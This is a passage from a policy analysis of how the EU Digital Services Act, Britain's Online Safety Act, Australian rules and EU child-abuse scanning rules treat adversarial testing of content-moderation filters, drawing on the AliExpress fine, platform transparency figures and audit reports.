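The Commission can issue guidelines that recommend more than the Act requires. These do not bind services, but Article 14 of the audit regulation requires auditors to consider relevant guidance. A recommendation to test can therefore affect an audit, even though ignoring it is not in itself a breach.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) concern risks to elections. They advise services to design their measures using what they know about earlier manipulation, including its tactics and techniques. The guidelines also recommend red-teaming generative AI systems before release, as a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes. That recommendation is about systems that produce content, such as chatbots and image generators, so it would cover an AI safety filter in such a system but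 not the moderation filter that checks what users post.

The Commission is now revising these guidelines. In *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, it promises measures to deter manipulation and respond to advances in AI, but does not mention testing. The consultation closed on 23 November 2026. Four days earlier, the national regulators on the European Board for Digital Services (2026) said they expected the Commission to adopt the new version before the end of the year.

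The guidelines on minors apply more widely, to all platforms open to children except most of those run by small firms. They recommend age checks that are "accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA*. Robustness is relevant here because children have a reason to try to get round them. However, an age check differs from a filter because it assesses the user rather than the content.

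On moderation, the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) highlights provisions on publishing moderation metrics and on letting independent reviewers examine a service's evaluations. The foundation, a children's rights charity, thinks these and the guidelines' other transparency provisions establish solid public oversight. They would help outsiders find a badly designed evaluation. But the reviewers would be examining the evaluation, not repeating it, so if the service never tried to evade its own filter, they could only point out the omission. The official text, which the European Commission (2025) published in October 2025, presents its measures as steps that "may help" platforms protect minors.

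### The AliExpress decision

In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, according to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). It did so partly because people could easily get round the marketplace's checks. The fine was the largest under the Act so far, ahead of the €200 million imposed on Temu, another marketplace, that May, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026).

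The Commission had already raised the concern about manipulation in its preliminary findings of June 2025, which described "systemic failures" in AliExpress's moderation systems that exposed it to "manipulation by malicious traders" (Brussels Signal, 2025). According to the final press release, AliExpress applied stricter checks to some kinds of product than to others, and some traders deliberately listed products in the wrong category to benefit from more lenient requirements. The company had too few staff to verify the categories, and its controls did not catch the false ones before publication. The release concluded that the checks "could be easily circumvented" (quoted in datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*). Traders also got round a system meant to stop them selling branded goods without authorisation.

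The decision faulted a moderation system for being open to manipulation, but the evasion was much cruder than the attacks researchers use against classifiers. Traders gave their listings a false category, and too few people were checking. They did not need to disguise a picture or reword a description to confuse a model. An adversarial test would probably have found the weakness quickly, but a manager might also have found it quickly by looking at a few hundred listings.

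The Commission also criticised how AliExpress measured its own performance. According to the full press release, available through CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, the company overestimated how well it detected and removed illegal products. It relied on a single quantitative indicator, which did not properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in similar form. A seller who relists a removed product with small changes is evading the filter, so measuring reappearance partly measures robustness. The Commission came closest here to faulting a company for not measuring resistance to evasion.

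The press release does not mention adversarial tests, however, or criticise AliExpress for not running any. The Commission's own tests, which seem to have been of another kind, found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to consumers before effectively removing them. The Commission also gathered evidence that large numbers of illegal products were still circulating despite moderation. This shows that moderation was failing, but not how much of the failure was due to deliberate evasion. The Commission's other sources were the company's risk assessments for 2023 and 2024, its answers to formal questions and information from third parties.

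The decision gives services a practical reason to test their filters even without an explicit duty, because they can be fined for a weakness that evaders have found, and a benchmark they chose themselves will not protect them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) similarly concludes that platforms need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show that their measures work. But the Commission took 28 months to decide the case after opening its investigation in March 2024, and the fine covered failures that lasted until at least June 2025. A yearly adversarial test could have exposed the category problem much sooner, if the tester had thought to check for it.

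*AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that AliExpress plans to appeal. If the courts disagree with the decision, it may carry less weight as a precedent. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*, the company objected that the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" and the improvements it had made. The Commission reduced the fine partly because the Act was new, a reason that will be less persuasive in later cases.

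AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for correcting the failures. The national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission has a further month to decide. Article 75 of the Act requires such a plan to include an independent audit of the corrective measures and to specify the audit's method. The Commission could therefore use the existing law to insist that the audit include a targeted adversarial test. Testers would copy the traders' own behaviour by submitting deliberately miscategorised listings, then count how many the new checks catch.

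### The evaluation of the Act

The European Commission has just begun a wider review of the Act. Its call for evidence, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, opened on 4 December 2026 and runs until 22 January 2027. The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The review will examine which services the Act covers, how it interacts with other laws and how it affects the EU's internal market. It will also cover several specific provisions, including those on codes of conduct, reporting illegal content, handling complaints and settling disputes out of court.

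Audits are not on that list. Respondents can still argue that audits should include adversarial tests, because the list is not exhaustive and the Commission also asks whether the Act has met its objectives. But the announcement contains no question about how auditors test filters or whose benchmarks they use. The Commission can change the audit rules without waiting for the evaluation, because Article 37(7) of the Act already empowers it to regulate how auditors work. It could amend Article 10(5) of its own regulation to make adversarial tests of moderation filters compulsory, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected.

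## What platform reports and audits have shown so far

Published evidence suggests that auditors don't run adversarial tests when the law leaves the choice to them. If they did, the case for making the tests compulsory would be weaker. In three yearly rounds of reports on very large services, from 2024 to 2026, auditors worked mainly from documents, records and samples of past decisions. Reviews of their work describe only one clear test of a filter, which concerned banned words in advertisements. The services publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation, but none of these figures measures robustness.

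### Accuracy figures from eight platforms

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures that eight large platforms reported for the second half of 2025, the first period under the Commission's common template. The last column of the table is a calculation, explained below, of how much of each platform's sample must have broken the rules; the platforms did not report it.

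| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
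| YouTube (users' content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's seemingly contradictory figures can all be true when violations are rare, as in the earlier invented example, where the filter had the same precision and recall. Facebook's filters missed 48% of the violating items in the sample.

The implied share follows from the other three figures. Call accuracy A, precision P and recall R, and suppose that a share s of the sample breaks the rules. For every violating item, the filter makes on average 1 − R misses and R(1 − P)/P false alarms. All the errors together make up 1 − A of the sample, so:

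s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For TikTok this gives 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. The formula assumes that a platform calculated all three figures from the same sample, using the usual definitions.

Facebook's and Instagram's results are consistent with testing on a sample of ordinary posts, but TikTok's and X's are not, unless most posts on those platforms break the rules. The most likely explanation is that TikTok and X measured recall on posts that a filter or a user had already flagged. Such a sample leaves out violating posts that nobody noticed, including any disguised well enough to get past the filter. TikTok's recall of 0.94 is therefore not evidence that its filters are better than Facebook's, which had a recall of 0.52 on what may have been a harder test.

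Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84, which does not fit its reported precision and recall. Accuracy can never be lower than precision plus recall minus one, which for Snapchat is 0.89. The company must have used different samples or unusual definitions for at least one of these figures.

YouTube's recall for users' content is the strangest number in the table. Taken literally, it means that about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules, and that the filter flagged 19 items, 16 of them correctly. Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the figure, though they say its contrast with the figure for YouTube's advertisements raises questions about how to interpret it. YouTube may have counted only posts that software removed on its own, so that a post that software flagged and a person removed counted as a miss.

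Platforms differ in what they call automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports, but classed none of their decisions as fully automated in the Commission's database of individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, while the database contains about 170,000. The reports and the database should describe the same activity, but the data alone cannot show which is right.

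The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. However, the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's breakdown as by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown, most likely because its content is mainly visual. A country figure can hide weak moderation in one language, since a single number for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German. Evaders could exploit that weakness by switching languages.

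Even if these figures were perfect, they would not measure robustness. A random sample of posts contains some that users have disguised, but the template does not count them separately. Their number also depends on how many people tried to evade the filters in those six months, so it would not measure how easily a determined person could succeed.

Trujillo and colleagues propose that software check every report for errors before publication. Such a check could catch wrong language codes and impossible combinations like Snapchat's, but it could not show whether a platform had chosen an easy sample. Finding that out requires examining how the platform took its measurements, which is part of an auditor's job.

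### Who audited, and by what methods

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024, and three accounting firms did 17 of them. Ernst & Young (EY) did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) credits EY with only nine audits but names ten EY clients: Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, five Google services, Pinterest and Snapchat. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert) also gives the three firms' total as 17.

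All the auditors except those two worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants who vouch for something other than past financial statements. It covers how to plan the work, gather evidence and report. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques the standard offers. An auditor can inspect documents or samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question them, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure to see whether it works as documented.

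Of the usual techniques under ISAE 3000, repeating a procedure comes closest to testing a filter, because an auditor could run posts through the filter again and compare the results. But the aim is to confirm that the system works as documented, whereas an adversarial tester looks for cases the documentation does not cover. ISAE 3000 does not rule out adversarial testing, but an accountant who follows the usual techniques has no particular reason to think of it. Solarova and colleagues add that these techniques suit systems that stay the same between checks, such as a ledger, while platforms keep changing their algorithms.

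Zornetta found that most first-round auditors relied more on substantive testing, which examines a sample of outcomes, than on checking the controls meant to produce those outcomes. For example, an auditor might sample moderation decisions and check whether staff followed the required steps. However, a sample of removed posts can measure only a filter's precision, not its recall.

To check the transparency reports, auditors mostly read documents, interviewed staff and compared published numbers with internal data. They found material inaccuracies at nearly all the platforms. But few auditors systematically compared the reports with the Commission's database, where Trujillo and colleagues later found large discrepancies.

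The auditors' sampling is hard to judge from outside. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that some second-round reports include a table of testing methods, while others do not consistently state the method for each obligation. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* quotes one of EY's tests for Facebook, in which EY inspected "a submission" through the form for reporting illegal content and confirmed that the sender received a receipt.

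Auditors also left the meaning of the law largely to their clients. EY agreed with Meta that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its reports on Facebook use the text of the Act as the audit criteria, supplemented where available by "management's definition". The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that a user is a minor. Meta defined reasonable certainty by the age the user had stated, and EY gave a positive conclusion. Under that definition, a child who enters a false date of birth counts as an adult, so the audit cannot count the most obvious way of evading the rule as a failure. Meta shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors, but that doesn't help a child it has not identified. FTI, by contrast, criticised X for relying on users' stated ages and warned that minors might see advertisements as a result.

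### How the opinions were spread

Sources differ on how well the services did in the first round. The table compares two counts of auditors' conclusions on individual obligations. It excludes obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The percentages for Zornetta come from adding up her figures for the 19 services.

| Round and source | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
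| 2024, Zornetta | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| 2024, KPMG | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| 2025, KPMG | 79% | 15% | 6% |

Zornetta found at least one breach at only eight of the 19 services. According to KPMG, 84% of the overall opinions that year were negative, or 16 services. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so Zornetta and KPMG must have classified many of the same conclusions differently. For instance, Zornetta's table shows no partly compliant obligations for X, although FTI marked some as "positive with comments". Auditors also added their own categories, which anyone counting conclusions has to fit into the official three.

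KPMG was counting its own audits along with its competitors', and as an auditor it has an interest in showing that the system is improving. Its count for the second round covers 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive one. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

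The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may reflect real progress. But KPMG's three percentages add up to 100%, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative, the negative share falls even though the service has not changed.

Audit opinions can also change sharply for reasons that are hard to see. Wikipedia complied with all 77 applicable obligations in Zornetta's first-round count, but a year later it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. This may be partly because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG then applied that opinion to every obligation in the article.

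Most of the negative conclusions had little to do with filters. In the second round, platforms did worst at telling people who had sent a notice what they had decided about it, with 43% of conclusions negative. Auditors also criticised late replies to complaints and slow handling of notices from officially recognised experts. Auditors can check all of these duties from records. The duty to reduce systemic risks is the one that most naturally covers moderation filters. On that duty, 30% of conclusions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, while auditors reached no conclusion on 17%. KPMG describes the comments as mainly about formal procedures, documentation and linking measures to controls.

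A positive conclusion may also depend as much on the auditor as on the service. In the four first-round reports that Solarova and colleagues studied, KPMG acknowledged that it could not confirm whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's method of telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" and reached a positive conclusion, but gave no method or error rate. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but services might well learn to prefer auditors who disclose less about what they could not verify.

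Scott and Jahangir report that some services had yet to publish their third-round audit reports on 1 December 2026, so any count of audit opinions would be incomplete. The audits now also cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by three KPMG staff (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). In one early result, the auditor FTI rejected its client's reasoning. Pornhub again declined to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

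### Whether any auditor tested a filter

Holznagel read most of the first-round reports to see whether auditors had logged in and tried the services themselves, and whether any had tried to circumvent a platform's measures. He found cautious tests described in abstract terms, and apparently no broad empirical testing. Albert reviewed how all 19 reports treated systemic risk and found that auditors had mostly made procedural checks, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure.

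The clearest exception is in KPMG's first audit of TikTok. According to Solarova and colleagues, KPMG tested that the moderation system "automatically blocks advertisements that use keywords that are not allowed", and the wording implies that the system passed. This was a real test of a filter, but a very easy one, because a filter that works from a list of words should always catch a word on the list. Someone trying to evade it would use a synonym or a changed spelling. The test also covered only advertisements, not users' posts, as it was part of auditing a rule against targeting advertisements with sensitive personal data.

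EY may also have taken some measurements in its work on YouTube's age system, but that system classifies users rather than content. EY considered manipulation of the service, as the Act requires, but it based its conclusion that YouTube had assessed this risk properly on "inspection of the rationale documented within the risk assessment", which is YouTube's own account of the problem.

FTI was more willing to test things itself. X's *Independent Audit*, which FTI wrote in 2024, reports that testers found the form for reporting illegal content available worldwide, although X had said it worked only in the EU. FTI also found that X had published too little about the accuracy and safeguards of its automated moderation and had not broken down its accuracy figures by language. More seriously, FTI found that X did not measure how effective its controls were and that its risk assessment needed to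 cover "manipulative actions". These findings come close to addressing evasion, but the summary of 72 findings mentions no test of a moderation filter, and FTI recommended that X improve its own measurements.

Several auditors declined to vouch for the platforms' algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG's on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended or with appropriate precision, and said it had examined them only as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. Holznagel replies that a suspicion of inconsistency is a reason to investigate. He is right at least about moderation filters, because the law requires effective measures and a filter's effectiveness depends largely on its errors.

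Auditors may have run adversarial tests that do not appear in the public record. Services publish the reports without their confidential annexes, and Solarova and colleagues examined only the rules on recommendations, minors and advertising. But the full reports must describe every test that the auditor planned, so the Commission can check whether any were adversarial. If so, it could publish the number without revealing how anyone evaded a filter.

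Practical difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap. Holznagel notes that under the NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal content in social networks, testers sent platforms a substantial number of notices and watched how they responded. This tested complaint handling rather than filters, but it shows that outsiders can test a live platform on more than a handful of examples.

### Opinions withheld during investigations

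Auditors have often reached no conclusion where the Commission was already investigating. Zornetta counts 53 such cases in the first round of audits: 19 at AliExpress, 14 each at Facebook and Instagram, and six at TikTok. For all four services, auditors gave no conclusion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the public did not learn whether the auditors thought the services' moderation was effective.

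EY argued in the Facebook audit that it could not form an opinion because the Commission's investigation might produce significant evidence against the company that EY had not seen. BDO, another accounting firm, gave a fuller version of this argument in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). It said it had not received enough documentation of the reasons and benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings, so it could not identify every risk to X's compliance or design suitable procedures to check that compliance. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members not to draw conclusions in many such cases.

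Albert thinks the unstated reason is liability, because an auditor who approves a practice that the Commission later punishes may face legal or professional trouble. In 2024 FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, found that X met its duty to keep a public archive of advertisements. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and put barriers in users' way, according to KPMG's summary of the decision.

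Holznagel nevertheless sees no legal basis for the practice, since nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it. The auditors could not cite a lack of cooperation from their clients, since EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Nor could they cite confidentiality, because the law lets services remove sensitive passages from the public version of the report. He adds that opening an investigation should itself count as a ground for "reasonable doubts", which under the audit rules oblige the auditor to carry out tests.

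His argument is especially strong for filters. If an auditor submits 500 disguised listings to a marketplace and 300 appear, that result is evidence about the filter regardless of what documents the Commission holds. The auditor might hesitate to say whether 300 failures amount to a breach, but could still report the number. In 2024, for example, KPMG gave no conclusion on the systemic risk duties that the Commission later fined AliExpress for breaching.

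### X's change of auditor

FTI, X's first auditor, went against the industry's advice by giving its conclusions even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, judging X's measures ineffective at reducing those risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard and did not consider that it might create risks of its own. Zornetta counts nine breaches in the full report.

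X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The Commission later did disagree with FTI about X's advertising archive, taking the stricter view and fining X. X hired BDO for the second round of audits.

BDO reached no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation, including the main ones on systemic risk. On another 14, such as suspending users who repeatedly post illegal content, X had reported no relevant events during the period, so BDO checked only the design of its processes. The remaining 51 conclusions were all positive or positive with comments. The overall opinion was negative, but BDO explained that this was only because of the ten missing conclusions, and that it would otherwise have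 been positive with comments. Comparing only the overall opinions would show two negative audits in a row and hide how different they were.

The difference is clearest in the protection of minors. FTI had found that X lacked sufficient controls to keep minors safe, partly because X relied on the age users entered. A year later, BDO raised only comments on the same obligation. X may have improved its controls in the meantime, or BDO may have accepted a less demanding benchmark, since BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks.

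Albert calls X's switch from FTI to BDO conspicuous, because BDO belonged to the industry group and X could expect it to withhold opinions where FTI had been most critical. No one has shown that X replaced FTI because of FTI's findings, and changing auditors is not suspicious in itself. AliExpress also did so that year, and some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect their independence. The Act bars an auditor from serving the same client for more than ten consecutive years but sets no minimum term, so a service can drop a critical auditor after a single report.

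## What Britain, Australia and other countries require

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator, Ofcom, checks compliance itself. Platforms do not have to hire auditors, so they cannot replace a critical one, as X could under the DSA. Britain also requires more evidence about evasion than the EU does. Developers seeking Ofcom accreditation for their detection software must show how it copes with deliberate attacks, though they run those attacks themselves. Australia requires some AI services to test their models, also in-house. The EU's special rules on child abuse material call for companies to count false alarms. None of these regimes routinely requires outsiders to try to defeat a filter.

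### Britain's codes of practice

Services covered by the Act must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them. According to Ofcom's summary of the law, they must then take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, limit how long such content stays online, and reduce the risks found in their latest assessment. A careful assessment would consider evasion, but these duties do not require services to test any filter.

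Ofcom turns the duties into codes of practice. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act. A service can use other measures if they meet the same duties, but it must record how they do so. The first codes took effect in March 2025, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026). The same statement introduced the rules on intimate images shared without consent, under which certain services should use perceptual hash matching "or demonstrably equivalent tools". A service that prefers another tool therefore needs evidence that the tool works as well. The code does not list evasion among the factors services should weigh, so the comparison need not cover it. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to put the measures in place.

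Ofcom announced its next set of final decisions on 16 November. Its *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified images of child abuse. It also extends hash matching for known child abuse images to more services, including pornography sites that carry users' uploads, and recommends hash matching for terrorism content.

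Detecting new images requires something like a classifier, whose robustness is harder to measure than that of hash matching. To test hash matching, a tester can add a harmless picture to a test database, alter a copy and check whether the copy still matches. A classifier doesn't compare an image with an original, so the tester needs realistic examples of what the classifier is meant to find.

In another of the November measures, Ofcom recommends that services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content. This should make evasion harder, because a banned user can't keep trying variations from the same account, but it does nothing about attempts that the service never notices.

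These measures are not yet in force. The minister for online safety, Murray, laid one new code and amendments to four existing codes before Parliament on 16 November (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes, so they cannot apply before January 2027. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on using such technology against a wider range of harms. Murray's statement and Ofcom's announcement describe the technology that services should use, but neither mentions testing it against people who try to evade it.

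Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require a service to perform a test or demonstration while officials watch remotely. Ofcom could, for example, ask a platform to run disguised test images through its filter and show the results. It may use this power when it needs information, but the Act does not require it to do so regularly.

### Minimum standards of accuracy

Ofcom has a stronger power over terrorism and child abuse content. It can send a service a technology notice, which orders the service to use a particular product. Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the product as meeting minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets on Ofcom's advice. For terrorism content, the notice can cover only public posts, but for child abuse content it can also cover private messages. Ofcom can instead order a service to make its best efforts to develop or find technology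 against child abuse content.

The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) rely on an audit of documents. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) The developer answers questions and submits evidence, and an assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and nothing if evidence is missing or appears misleading. The questions cover 16 objectives under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

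To pass, a product must score at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, and 60 on each of the four principles. It must also score at least 60 overall, but any product that meets the threshold for each principle will do so, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, with robustness weighted at 30%.

Ofcom defines robustness as reliable performance under various conditions, including unexpected ones, so the principle covers cybersecurity, recovery from failures and use on different devices as well as resistance to evasion. Objective 3.5, one of the principle's five, addresses evasion. It requires a product to respond effectively to "a wide range of adversarial attacks" while remaining accurate. The draft's definition of such attacks includes altering material to deceive the technology.

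Ofcom also published examples of the questions it might ask. There are three for objective 3.5:

1. How does the developer reduce the risk of circumvention?
2. How does it adapt the product to new kinds of alteration?
3. How does the product handle advanced adversarial attacks, according to evidence from simulations?

Full marks on the third question require regular testing, and Ofcom expects records of both the procedure and the results. A developer therefore has to run adversarial tests to get full marks, but may not need them to pass. Suppose an assessor gives a product 5 points for the first answer, 1 for the second and none for the third. The total is 6 out of 15, or 40 out of 100, which is the pass mark. The product would still need 60 for robustness as a whole, but good answers about security, recovery and devices could make up the difference. With weak evidence on all three questions,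 it would score 20 and fail. Ofcom may still change the questions. Giving adversarial testing its own objective would close this gap, but the objectives are part of the standards, so the government would have to approve the change.

The objective on performance metrics is much stricter. It has five sample questions, so a score of 80 requires full marks on at least four of them. A developer can get full marks on the main question only if somebody independent has verified its results. However, every developer must report only one figure, the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the product wrongly flags. The invented filter described earlier flagged 22 of 999,000 lawful posts, a rate of about 0.002%, but missed almost half of the violating posts. Ofcom expects developers to report missed items where relevant, but the draft sets no minimum recall.

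### Why Ofcom rejected independent performance testing

In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on two versions of the scheme. One was the document audit alone. The other added independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run all products of the same kind on the same dataset. Ofcom proposed to use the results to calculate a benchmark threshold for each of several metrics. Even this version would have measured resistance to evasion only if the dataset included disguised material.

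Some respondents wanted a common test. The National Crime Agency said that testing every product on the same real material could build trust in the results. Videntifier, which provides hash matching technology, suggested a standard test database. Ofcom replied that even if it prescribed a dataset, there would be no straightforward way to know whether developers had tested honestly or had processed the material to make their products look more accurate.

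This is a good reason to distrust a developer's own test on a shared dataset, but it applies equally to the simulated attacks in objective 3.5, which developers also run themselves. It therefore supports having someone else run the tests.

Ofcom is more convincing about timing. X had asked for continuous evaluation of how products perform on X itself, and Ofcom answered that at accreditation it does not yet know which service will use a product. Before it issues a notice, it will consider whether independent compatibility testing is appropriate for the platform. Ofcom could learn more from a test at that stage than from a laboratory test, because a filter's results depend heavily on its threshold and the material it sees, as the conflicting results for Perspective showed. That would also be a natural point to add an adversarial test, but Ofcom has not promised one, and a product could suit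 a platform well and still be easy to evade.

Ofcom also has to decide which updates to an accredited product would require a new accreditation. Cyacomb, a maker of detection software, asked about this, and Ofcom deferred the question until it sets up the scheme. The question matters because the results of Ng and colleagues suggest that an update can make a filter easier to evade.

Ofcom is willing to accept the accuracy figures that platforms publish under the DSA as evidence. These figures are poor evidence about evasion because some platforms' samples appear to leave out posts that nobody flagged.

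The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Before Ofcom can order the use of any product, Ofcom says that it or an appointed body must set up an accreditation process and the product must pass. PUBLIC, a consultancy, studied the practicalities for Ofcom in 2025, including costs, timing and staffing. Ofcom must also commission a report from a skilled person before it issues a notice. It acknowledges that suitable technology may not yet exist.

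Ofcom said in May that it knew of no other regulator that had tried to accredit such technology or set minimum standards for its accuracy. Other regulators could therefore copy Britain's scheme, including its weaknesses.

### Red teaming since 2024

Ofcom looked at adversarial testing of generative AI before it wrote these standards. Its discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, published in July 2024, created no duties but set out ten practices that companies could consider, such as defining in advance which harms to look for. It also warned that a red team cannot find every weakness.

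Two years later, red teaming was still voluntary under the codes. Ofcom's November 2026 announcement does not list it among the measures that services should take. The closest successor is the request for simulated attacks in objective 3.5, but that applies only to developers seeking accreditation for products that detect terrorism or child abuse content, so it does not affect a chatbot company with no such product.

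The British government has also tried to remove a legal obstacle to testing. In November 2025 it proposed letting authorised AI developers and child protection organisations check whether a model can generate child abuse images. Without that permission, a tester who succeeded could be committing a crime. The proposal would not require anyone to run these tests.

### Australia's codes, standards and notices

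Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft codes for their sectors, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers the codes if they protect the public adequately. If a draft falls short, eSafety can write a binding standard instead. It has written one standard for messaging, gaming and dating services and another for websites, file storage and some generative AI services. Both took effect in December 2024.

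Under the standards, many of these services must use systems or technology, such as hash matching, to detect known child abuse material. A service is excused if this is not technically feasible or would mean building a weakness into its encryption, but it must then take appropriate alternative action. The duty to detect known material does not require a service to measure how much altered material gets through, so a service could install and run a hash matching tool without knowing how robust it is.

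Under the rules for generative AI, providers of services at high risk of producing the most serious kinds of illegal material must regularly review and test their models for that risk, then adjust them to reduce misuse. This gives providers a strong reason to test adversarially, since people who want such material will rephrase a request that the model refuses, and testing only direct requests would be a poor check on misuse. But the standard does not set a threat model, a number of attempts or a passing score, and the provider can do all the testing itself. eSafety can demand reports on compliance, and a court can impose penalties of tens of millions of Australian dollars.

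eSafety also gathers information through transparency notices. The government has set out Basic Online Safety Expectations for platforms, which are not enforceable in themselves, but a company must answer when eSafety formally asks how it is meeting them. In July 2024 eSafety ordered eight services, including WhatsApp, Discord and Snapchat, to report every six months for two years on how they tackle child abuse material. The questions cover the tools a service uses and where it uses them, which has allowed eSafety to publish gaps that companies had not disclosed. In October 2023 it fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer some of its questions properly.

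A notice of this kind could ask a company whether it had ever tested its filters against disguised material. If the company answered no, publishing that answer would put pressure on it to start testing. But eSafety would still be relying on the company's own account, and could not tell from the answer how well the filters work.

The digital duty of care that the Australian government proposed in November 2024, and consulted on a year later, would go further. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, instead of waiting for complaints about particular posts. Attempts to evade filters are foreseeable, but whether platforms would have to test for them depends on what the law or eSafety's guidance counts as a reasonable step. The EU's experience with similarly general duties suggests that platforms and their auditors will not choose adversarial testing if the law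 leaves the choice to them.

### EU rules on detecting child abuse material

The EU has separate rules for private messages, which EU privacy law normally protects from scanning. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption that lets messaging and email services voluntarily scan for child abuse material. Among other conditions, a service that relies on the exemption must use technology reliable enough to keep its error rate as low as possible, and must correct the consequences of any mistake without delay.

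The service must also publish an annual report that includes the number and share of false positives for each technology, the measures the service took to limit errors, and the error rate it achieved. National data protection authorities supervise the scanning.

These rules mainly protect people whose private messages a filter wrongly flags, which is understandable in a law that permits an exception to privacy. But the regulation does not require services to estimate how much illegal material they miss, or require anyone to test whether users can get past the filter. When the European Commission reviewed the first reports in December 2023, the companies' data were too incomplete and inconsistent for it to determine whether the scanning was proportionate.

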